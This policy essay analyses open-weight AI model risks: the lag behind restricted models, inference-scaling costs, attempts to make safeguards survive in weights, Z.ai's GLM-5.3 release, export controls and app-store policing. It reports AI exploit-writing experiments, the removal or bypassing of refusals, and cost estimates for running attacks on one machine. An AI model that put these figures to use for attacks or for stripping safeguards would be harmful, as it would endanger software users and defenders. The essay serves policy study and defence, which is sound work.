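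The GPT-5.5 example is weaker because OpenAI still controlled access to that model. Lambert's evidence is directly about open weights, but one month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to trace an attack. When someone runs the model privately, there are also no provider records that could link it to the attack. The lack of known attacks is a reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but it gives little guidance about the coming year.

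The next buffer has started. The programmer at jyn.dev expects an open-weight model from Z.ai to match GPT-6 Astra by about September 2027. If AISI's range of 4 to 7 months held, a match would come between January and April. AISI cautions that nobody knows whether the lag will stay the same, and a skill that depends on long, complicated attacks might take longer to spread. A browser maker could do a lot in either period, but a hospital that takes a year to replace a system would have to begin before anyone has found the flaws that make the replacement urgent.

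## Does heavy computing at the time of use keep the strongest AI in data centres?

Users of an open-weight model still have to pay for the computing to run it, even when it matches a restricted model. That cost is small for a short question, but AI models now get some of their best results through inference scaling, which means working on one task for hours or days, or making many attempts at it. If most of a model's ability came from inference scaling, a criminal could download the same weights as a large company and achieve much less with them. The owners of data centres would then keep some control over the strongest AI.

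### Why chips could matter more than weights

This argument comes from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) by Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford. Ord first described how developers had improved their models by spending ever more computing power on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The developer pays for pre-training once, and anyone who obtains the weights gets the full benefit. But by late 2024, employees of leading companies were reporting that much larger pre-training runs brought only modest gains. At about the same time, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and showed that it did better on hard mathematics when it used more computation on each problem.

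Ord took a rough exchange rate from earlier studies. Ten times more computation per task often improves a model about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, Ord wrote this as:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations and a user then gives it 10,000 times the usual computation on a task, the model would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ operations. This assumes that each tenfold increase in computation at the time of use is equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training computation (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8).

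Someone who copies a model's weights gets only the part of this performance that came from training. Ord considered a scenario in which pre-training stalled at the level of GPT-4 while developers used 100 times more computation per task. A thief would save the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year, but would still have to pay for the extra computation on every task. At scale, that would cost far more than the training. The same applies to people who download open weights legally, so Ord concluded that open weights would become less valuable to their users, less dangerous and less strategically important.

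Heavy computing at the time of use would make chips matter more, even to the developer. Companies use their training chips to run a model once training ends. If each task needs 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day of release.

In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Ord wrote in it that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open weights, a qualifier that the first version lacked. Ord also added an exception for attackers who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. They can afford to spend heavily on each task, so more models become good enough for them. For this kind of misuse, inference scaling could make open weights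 more dangerous.

The revision also gives a reason to doubt that governments could rely on controlling chips instead. Training a large model works best in a single data centre, but inference can run in many places and many more companies can supply it. Ord therefore expected customer checks, monitoring of data centres and export controls on chips to become less effective.

### What extra computation buys

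Later evidence supports Ord's premise for hacking and programming. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how much models solved with token budgets ranging from small to very large. Models solved about 8% of the short hacking tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million.

AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task lifted the time horizon for hacking from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the advantage of having more chips may be growing.

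An agent, an AI model that carries out a task step by step using tools such as a command line, needs more tokens for tasks that take people longer. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. AISI has checked this only for hacking and software engineering, and token use varies a lot between individual tasks.

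Extra computation helps less outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five tests in other fields. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets in advanced mathematics, in command-line work and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI found that computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit.

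In half of these runs, and in all of the hacking runs, the testers told the model when it had succeeded. A real hacker gets similar feedback, because an exploit either works or fails. A model cannot find out by reasoning alone whether its advice on producing a toxin is right. Heavy computing may therefore help less with chemical and biological weapons, Ord's example, than with hacking, although none of these tests measured help with weapons.

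### A 100-million-token run on one machine

AISI's simulated attack on a company network shows what these budgets mean for someone with a single computer. No model completed the 32 steps with a budget below 30 million tokens, and AISI set a limit of 100 million per run. A machine with memory as fast as a top gaming card's, and enough of it to hold GLM-5.2, could write at most 50 tokens per second with that model. At that speed:

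100,000,000 tokens ÷ 50 tokens per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

The real time would be much shorter, because McFadyen and colleagues counted input, output and reasoning together, and an agent writes only a small part of that total. At each step the agent receives the full record of its earlier commands and their results, so the same text is counted many times. The machine can reuse the calculations it stored when it first processed that text. In a benchmark of coding agents by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), this was possible for more than 95% of the input.

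The split between reading and writing varies from run to run, so this is only an illustration. Suppose the model writes 1 million tokens and the machine can reuse 95% of the other 99 million, which leaves about 5 million tokens of new input to read. Writing takes 5.6 hours at 50 tokens per second. Reading takes a little over two hours at 650 tokens per second, the rate at which the Axel Labs machine, with its single gaming card, read a long log. The whole run takes about eight hours, plus the time the commands need on the target network. If the model wrote 5 million tokens instead, the run would take about 30 hours. The network engineer could start a security check in the evening and read the results the next day, and an intruder with the same machine could do the same with an attack.

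Renting is far cheaper than buying the machine. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI cautions that real computing costs may differ because it ran the open-weight models through other companies. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far in the attack than GLM-5.2. A server able to hold GLM-5.2 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so buying one would pay off only after hundreds of $46 runs.

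Saving money is therefore a weak reason for an attacker to own the hardware, and avoiding observation is a stronger one. The company that serves the model could refuse a run, although the customer checks the US government proposed in 2024 would probably not have covered the run.

### What long runs achieved in 2026

Some of this year's results needed budgets of this size or larger. McFadyen and colleagues note that a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this test to make progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. At AISI's price for Opus 4.6, a billion tokens would cost about $850.

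The clearest case involving an open-weight model is GLM-5.3, which built attacks on Firefox from published security fixes. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving the model up to 48 hours for each release. The fastest attack took 12 hours. In one attempt, the model found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still blocked the attack. The model then diagnosed crashes, abandoned approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. With a small computing budget, it would have had to stop long before that.

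The cost of about $1,000 per release excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. They also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. That spending did not make up for whatever the model lacked, although they think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have worked.

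This experiment also tests the idea that data centres keep control of heavy computing. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through companies that ran it on data-centre chips and could have refused the requests. None did, including Z.ai. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they judged their actions otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

Doing the same on one machine would have been slow. If GLM-5.3 costs about as much per token as AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, $1,000 buys roughly 2 billion tokens, which a machine working at the pace of the eight-hour example would need about a week to process. Firefox now ships an update every week, so the attack might be ready just as users received the fix. Someone attacking software whose owners update it once a year would still have plenty of time.

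### How fast the capacity to run agents is growing

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Li calculated this in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* by combining chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. Capacity to run agents grew faster because newer chips have improved more at running models than at raw arithmetic.

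Epoch AI separately estimated that the chips available at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request contains. Even the lower figure equals the output of ten million machines generating 50 tokens per second each. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

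This growth helps data-centre owners most when the number of agents matters. A gang with one server can run a few agents at a useful speed, while a large company or a state can run many thousands. The chips are also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power shipped worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, so the US government could regulate most of it through domestic law. Export controls are less secure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

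More capacity should make rented runs cheaper, unless demand grows faster. At OpenAI, for example, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in October, according to Epoch AI. If growing demand raises prices, small users would be affected first, including attackers who rent.

### Why the barrier weakens over time

Ord's case for worrying less about open weights holds only while the gains from long reasoning are not built into the weights. Developers can build in some of those gains by distillation, which means training a model on answers that took heavy computation to produce.

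Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure consulted the network thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the results of the search, then repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the network and search together had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts who will win a game. The best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s. Ord reports that the network alone reached 3,055, the level of a professional player, with a tiny fraction of the computation per move. But the full system would beat the network alone almost every time, so the best play still needed heavy computing.

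As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a company successfully repeat this cycle with language models. A single round is common, as when DeepSeek distilled R1 into a much smaller model. The developers of that smaller model and of GLM-5.3 did the extra computation during training, so everyone who downloads the weights benefits from it.

Prices are also falling. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Some of the difference probably reflects Anthropic's profit margin. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites a wider Epoch AI study in which the price of a given level of AI performance fell faster than that of any other transformative technology in history.

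Many harmful tasks need little computation. A skilled writer can write a phishing email in about a minute, and a laptop can produce one almost instantly. Puri's estimates of the computation needed for whole campaigns of fraud and disinformation were also modest. Inference scaling offers little protection against these harms, because more computation would hardly improve the result.

An attacker can also wait. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 took only months to approach Mythos Preview. Someone who waits gets stronger weights, cheaper chips and models that solve some tasks with fewer tokens. Flaws in well-maintained software may be fixed in the meantime, but many old systems stay vulnerable for years, and people remain open to fraud.

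### Which tasks still favour a data centre

The table applies these figures to jobs of different sizes. It uses GLM-5.2 on one machine writing 50 tokens per second, and assumes that longer jobs reuse as much input as the eight-hour example.

| Work for a skilled person | Tokens | One machine, nothing reused | One machine, most input reused | Rented, at AISI's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a minute | 5,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 2 minutes | Less than a cent |
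| An hour or more | 5 million | 28 hours | About 25 minutes | About $2 |
| AISI's simulated attack, about 20 hours | 100 million | 23 days | About 8 hours | $46 |
| A week or more | 5 billion | Over 3 years | About 16 days | About $2,300 |

For short tasks, and for questions where more thinking adds little, data centres offer an attacker no noticeable advantage. Anyone with good enough weights can do this work, and Ord's original conclusion does not apply.

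It is less clear whether a single long task needs a data centre. A patient attacker can finish one on a single powerful machine in hours or weeks, and the agent has to take many of its steps in order, which limits how much extra chips can help. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across parallel attempts worked worst on software, command-line and mathematics tasks, where the model builds on its earlier steps. Hacking resembles those tasks, so the main obstacle for a patient attacker is the price of the machine, which a criminal group or state can afford. One machine may be too slow for an urgent task, because the security flaw may be fixed before it finishes.

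Heavy computing protects best against large-scale attacks. Running AISI's simulated attack against 5,000 companies would keep one machine busy for more than four years, even with most input reused. At AISI's rental price for GLM-5.2, the attacks would cost about $230,000, and the company serving the model could notice that customer much more easily than one who spends $46.

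## Can safeguards or release rules reach a model that anyone can download?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to finish its safety work first, because afterwards it cannot see who uses the model or repair other people's copies. Before publication, it can shape what the model learns and decide who gets access first, and a government can set conditions or forbid the release. These measures could limit the next dangerous model, but they cannot affect models that people have already downloaded.

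### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can undo that training and switch off any separate filter that comes with the model. Tse and colleagues still recommend supplying such filters, because they prevent accidental misuse and give other companies something to build on. A safeguard has to withstand the most capable attackers, because one skilled team can strip it from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

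A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the text the model first learns from. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To filter the text, they used a list of telltale terms to flag possibly dangerous documents, then a classifier to select which of those to discard.

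The researchers then attacked the finished models by training them on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after initial training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks.

That is the best result so far for any safeguard in open weights, but the models were tiny. GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits, has over a hundred times as many parameters. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. As Tse and colleagues point out, researchers also don't yet know which training text produces which ability, so a developer cannot be sure what to remove.

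Filtering training text probably suits biology better than hacking. Attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so a thorough filter would damage the programming skill that most customers want. Filtering also does not stop a developer from adding a skill later through practice, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

Other researchers try to make safeguards survive further training. During development, they repeatedly simulate an attacker who retrains the model, and adjust the weights so that retraining doesn't restore the dangerous ability. The goal is to make removing a safeguard about as expensive as training a new model. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues called this work promising but hard to make robust. A related method, unlearning, tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to hide the knowledge instead,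 and that attackers can easily recover it.

These defences are also difficult to test, and some tests have made them look more durable than they were. A safeguard has to survive every kind of change that users make, including quantization, which shrinks a model to fit on a smaller machine. Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident. For example, a law firm may weaken a model's refusals by adapting it to the firm's own harmless documents.

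A newer idea is to confine risky abilities to separate parts of the network during initial training and leave those parts out of the published version. A developer could then offer the full model to vetted customers through its API and publish the rest. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown the technique only at small scale.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

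Z.ai wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that its hacking skill "developed faster than we expected", but Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks. Z.ai may have wanted a model that was better at finding flaws and ended up with one that was also much better at exploiting them.

The delay gave defenders some benefit. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux, and rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code. The search for those flaws was finished before the weights came out, though two weeks was still a short time to write and install the fixes. Anthropic's partners had more than four months with Mythos Preview before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

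The work on safeguards achieved less. Z.ai said it had added protections against malicious requests, but when Anthropic tested the published model, simple techniques got past them most of the time. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai itself acknowledged in August that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model. Better refusals would have done little to stop a determined attacker, who could remove them.

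Delaying the release at least gave Z.ai the chance to keep the weights private if a security partner found something alarming. But the company announced the length of the delay in advance and gave no public sign of what finding would have made it cancel the release. The model's download page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions by other people. Some downloads are repeats, but no recall could reach all the copies.

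### A framework for deciding what to publish

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse et al.), which adapts a more general framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. For models of intermediate risk, the general framework relies on checking customers, filtering requests and overseeing where companies deploy the model. All three measures require the developer to control access, so they do not work for open weights.

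Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things:

- the settings in which people will run the model
- who might misuse it, and with what resources
- what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards
- how well society can withstand and recover from the harm

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together outpace the fourth. For the third, the developer should assess the most dangerous version a well-equipped team could make, rather than the version being published. It should therefore treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

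The result places the model in one of three zones. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary documentation and testing. It should release a yellow model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer an API while it decides whether to release the weights, and it should withhold a red model. If a developer discovers that a model is red only after publishing it, the weights are already out, and Tse and colleagues can only recommend measures elsewhere in society.

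The framework's advice is sensible, but a company could follow it and still publish almost anything. It calls for a "holistic judgment", which the company that profits from the release makes, and doesn't specify how much resilience offsets a given level of ability. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice, although three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai. They also argue that an open-weight model's remaining risk depends largely on whether its safeguards survive modification. By that reasoning, if GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to publish on 14 August, only repairs made by defenders could have changed that, not two more weeks of safety training.

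Resilience is also uneven, and a developer that publishes weights cannot choose to send them only to places that are ready.

All of this is voluntary. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Meta, for example, published its most advanced models of early 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues want developers to earn the right to release a model openly by showing that they can manage its risks.

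Licences are a weak substitute for access controls. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Tse and colleagues say that the original restrictions often disappear when people modify a model and upload it again. They see download sites such as Hugging Face as the best remaining place for customer checks. A site can ask people who they are before they download a model, but it cannot check those who get a copy from someone else.

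### What a release adds

Many disputes about open weights turn on the comparison that people make. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = risk after the release − risk from the tools people already have

Publishing a model's weights adds little risk if criminals can already get the same help from a search engine or another model. Tse and colleagues use this test to decide how much checking a release needs. They call for the most intensive testing and an outside audit if the model exceeds the best hosted ones, standard evaluations if it matches them, and only light measures if it is well below them.

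How much GLM-5.3 adds to attackers' abilities depends heavily on which models they can already use. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, while OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5. GLM-5.3 gives attackers nothing new if they can use GPT-5.6 Sol freely. If OpenAI's filters stop them, the fair comparison is with other open-weight models, and GLM-5.3 was a large addition to those. Kimi K3, for example, came out a month earlier and scored 32.2. The second comparison seems more accurate, because the attacks that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with safeguards.

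The test also becomes more permissive with every release. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It scored 24.4 in Z.ai's tests, and Kimi K3 scored 7.8 points higher. Suppose a regulator allowed any release that added fewer than 10 points to the best open-weight score. Kimi K3 would pass, and three more releases with equal gains would reach GLM-5.3's level without breaking the rule. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases can add up, and recommend that developers periodically review the total. A regulator could avoid the problem by measuring gains from a fixed date, but it would then have to justify blocking a model that was barely better than one already available.

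Measuring ability alone can also miss an important change in how many people can run a model. GLM-5.3 Flash may have no skills that GLM-5.3 lacks, but it needs less than half the memory, so many more people can run it.

### Where a government can still act

Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026) that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

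US export rules probably cover private model weights but not published ones, so a licence requirement could bind a developer until it publishes. After that, governments can still reach the companies that serve the model to customers and the makers of the chips it runs on, but they have no practical way to reach a person who already has the file and a suitable machine.

An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls on publishing models would force developers to check every customer, which would end open access, and would still do little about domestic misuse. An American criminal would not need an export licence to use an American model. A supporter could answer that the controls are meant to end open access to a few exceptionally dangerous models, but preventing domestic misuse would still require a different kind of rule.

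The other weakness is that each government has power mainly over its own developers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The US government could stop an American company from publishing a comparable model, but only the Chinese government could have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3.

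### What the US, the EU and China do now

The three largest regulators treat weights in very different ways. China's column describes a draft.

| | United States | European Union | China (draft of October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing new weights | No federal restriction | Allowed, with safety duties for the most powerful models | Prohibited for some technologies; licence for others, simplified for open-source releases |
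| Weights already public | Probably exempt from export controls | Duties for people who change a model significantly | Outside the controls |
| Access through an API | Treated as an export in the June 2026 order, since withdrawn | Same safety duties for the provider | Outside the controls |

In January 2025 the Biden administration put some private model weights under export control but excluded published ones. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials have since talked of restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models through distillation. Axios reported in August 2026 that the administration also seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models as they approached the ability of hosted ones. Industry has resisted, and Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that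 open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier, though it concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks".

The EU allows developers to publish model weights. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties apply even if the model has an open licence, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor misuse after publishing weights, so it concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release.

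Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, identifies a gap in that approach. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, but removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power. The EU therefore regulates the compute-intensive training of the original model but misses the later change that makes it dangerous. Smaller models that run on home computers may fall below the threshold.

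China's position is changing fastest. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this as a commitment to both aims without a decision yet on how to balance them. Reuters reported the same month that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

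On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would prohibit exports of technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The prohibitions would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The government took comments until 15 November.

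The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through an API or a website, but would require permission to send restricted technology abroad for local deployment. Lutnick's June order against Anthropic instead restricted foreigners' use of a hosted model. China's distinction better fits the practical difference between hosted and downloaded models, because a provider can cut off an API customer later but cannot take back weights.

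The draft's effect on a model like GLM-5.3 is less clear. The weights of GLM-5.3 are already public, so the draft does not cover them. A successor would be a general-purpose model that also finds flaws and writes exploits, and it is unclear from the reports whether it would count as a restricted technology, a prohibited one or neither. Simplified licensing suggests that Beijing expects open releases to continue, but CNAS saw the draft as a sign of a possible shift in China's long support for open models. Its *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examined what such a shift would mean for AI sovereignty, the ability of other countries to run AI on their own terms.

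### Would restriction only move the risk?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative would move the danger to places where nobody can see it. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For many other countries, a downloaded model is the realistic way to use AI without sending their data abroad. If governments closed that route, Gomes expects people would turn to unofficial channels or providers outside Western rules, or depend more on a few foreign cloud companies.

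Much of this argument relies on two pieces of evidence. By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

The survey and the smuggling evidence both show that people get around restrictions, but not that total risk rises as a result. The employees in the survey wanted help with their work, whereas a ban on publishing exploit-writing models would matter to a much smaller group. Smuggling also costs money and exposes smugglers to arrest, so an imperfect control can still reduce the number of people who get through. Gomes's case is strongest for ordinary models, where the lost benefits are large and the danger is small.

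Gomes also argues that restricting weights misses the real weakness, because customers can undo the safeguards of hosted models too when the provider lets them fine-tune. That is a fair criticism of careless providers. But a provider can inspect the training examples, monitor the altered model and withdraw it, and nobody can do those things for a copy on a private server. Gomes prefers controls built into chips, but these would take years to cover the hardware people already own.

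Much of the American debate is about whether restricting American open-weight models would push users to Chinese ones. Schiffer, writing in Just Security in August 2026, argued that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead universities, start-ups and foreign governments to build on Chinese models instead. Hedlin concludes that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority.

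This is a good argument about ordinary users, who would benefit from a model with better safeguards and have no reason to remove them. It is weaker for attackers, who can pick whichever model suits them. A safer American model would reduce misuse only if the dangerous alternatives stopped appearing, and that now depends partly on Beijing. If China starts requiring licenses for its strongest releases, the claim that American restraint achieves nothing will weaken, because people would have fewer Chinese models to switch to. Licensing would also leave the countries Gomes writes about with fewer models of any kind.

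The Tech Policy Press article calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues against exempting their developers from duties to reduce foreseeable risks, since everyday use of open models causes harm just as everyday use of closed ones does. The EU already imposes such duties, including on foreign companies that offer a model in Europe. A developer in Beijing or San Francisco that wants European customers therefore has a reason to test its model before publishing it. If the developer ignores these duties, regulators can fine it and remove its model from the European market, but people in Europe who have the weights can keep running them.

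## Can operating systems and app stores police AI that runs on the device?

Anyone with a model's weights still needs an operating system to run them. Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly all phones, run the two main app stores and supply their own small AI models. They can refuse an app, remove it from the store or change a phone's software after it is sold, which gives them a form of control over local AI that governments and model developers lack.

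### How a model gets onto a device

Some models come with the operating system. Apple's Foundation Models framework gives app developers direct access to the language model behind Apple Intelligence (Apple, 2025). Google's equivalent model is Gemini Nano. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Google engineers explained that all apps on an Android phone share a single copy of it.

Apple and Google both attach conditions to developers' use of their on-device models. Apple's developer licence requires app makers to follow its acceptable-use requirements and maintain "reasonable guardrails", according to Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* forbids developers from extracting Gemini Nano's weights or using it to build competing models. It also holds them to a general list of prohibited uses, which includes fraud, terrorism,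 child sexual abuse and intimate images made without consent, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google builds in features that block harmful content, but its *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their own apps.

This arrangement keeps only some of the controls available on a hosted model. Requests to Gemini Nano stay on the phone, so Google cannot review them the way OpenAI reviews ChatGPT conversations, and no one notices when a user repeatedly tries to get past the filter. But according to Google's *Gemini Nano*, a system service keeps the model up to date. Google can therefore fix a weak safeguard on phones already in use, which Z.ai cannot do with copies of GLM-5.3.

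Apple can also limit how people use its models. It warns in its usage terms that Apple Intelligence features may have usage limits. In the legal notice for its Mac command-line tool, it forbids people to use the models through other software "except as expressly permitted". In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer asked whether that rules out an app that uses the model on customers' own Macs.

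These terms restrain developers who want to use the built-in model. They matter little to someone who wants a model without filters, because they can use another one. Google publishes the weights of Gemma 4, which shares its architecture with Gemini Nano.

An app can also supply its own model. If the weights are included in the app, the store's reviewers cannot tell from reading them which requests the model will fulfil. They have to test it, and they can try only a few requests. A developer might also have the app download the weights after approval. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* forbids apps to download code that changes their features, but weights are not code in the usual sense, so it is unclear whether the rule covers them. Apple's rule for its Mac store is wider and mentions "resources" as well as code.

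Finally, users can download open-weight models themselves and run them on their own computers with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. People usually install these programs from the makers' websites, so no app store reviews the program or the model.

| How the model arrives | What Apple or Google can inspect | What they can refuse | What they can undo later |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the operating system | The model, before release, but not users' requests | Requests, through built-in filters, and apps that break the terms | They can replace the model in an update |
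| Inside an app from their store | The app and any weights it contains | The app and its developer's account | They can stop new downloads, but installed copies may keep working |
| Through a program such as Ollama | At most the program, for malware | The program, if they treat it as malware | Very little, because other programs can run the same weights |

### What the stores forbid

Apple has long banned pornography from its store, including apps that generate it. It tightened its rules on 16 October 2026 (Vránová, 2026, *Apple zpřísnil pravidla App Storu kvůli intimním deepfakům*). Apps that create content with AI must now actively prevent intimate images made without consent and remove any that appear. A new rule also lets Apple close a developer's account for disguising hidden features in an app's code. These rules cover what an app does, whether its model runs on the phone or on a server.

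Another Apple rule may encourage local AI. Apps must tell users and get their permission before sharing personal data with an outside AI company, according to Cult of Mac's *New Apple rules keep apps from sending data to third-party AI*. A developer who runs the model on the phone does not need this permission.

A Google spokesman told the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, that its store bans sexual content and apps that let users "nudify images of people". But Android has always let people install apps from elsewhere, known as sideloading. Google (2025) announced that developers would have to prove who they are before their apps, including sideloaded ones, could be installed on certified Android devices, meaning those Google has approved.

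The first stage of Android developer verification took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It began with apps from seven participating stores, including Samsung's and Xiaomi's, a narrower scope than Google had first planned. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 and covers apps from any source.

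Users will still be able to install unregistered apps, but only after extra steps that include a 24-hour wait, according to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). Google also offers students and hobbyists a limited account that lets them share an app with up to 20 devices without a government ID or a fee (*Android developer verification*).

Developer verification resembles the customer checks proposed for cloud companies and has the same weakness. Google learns who made an app, but not what the app's model will do or who is using it. Verification should make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name, but it doesn't stop a respectable developer from distributing a general-purpose AI app that runs any model the user loads.

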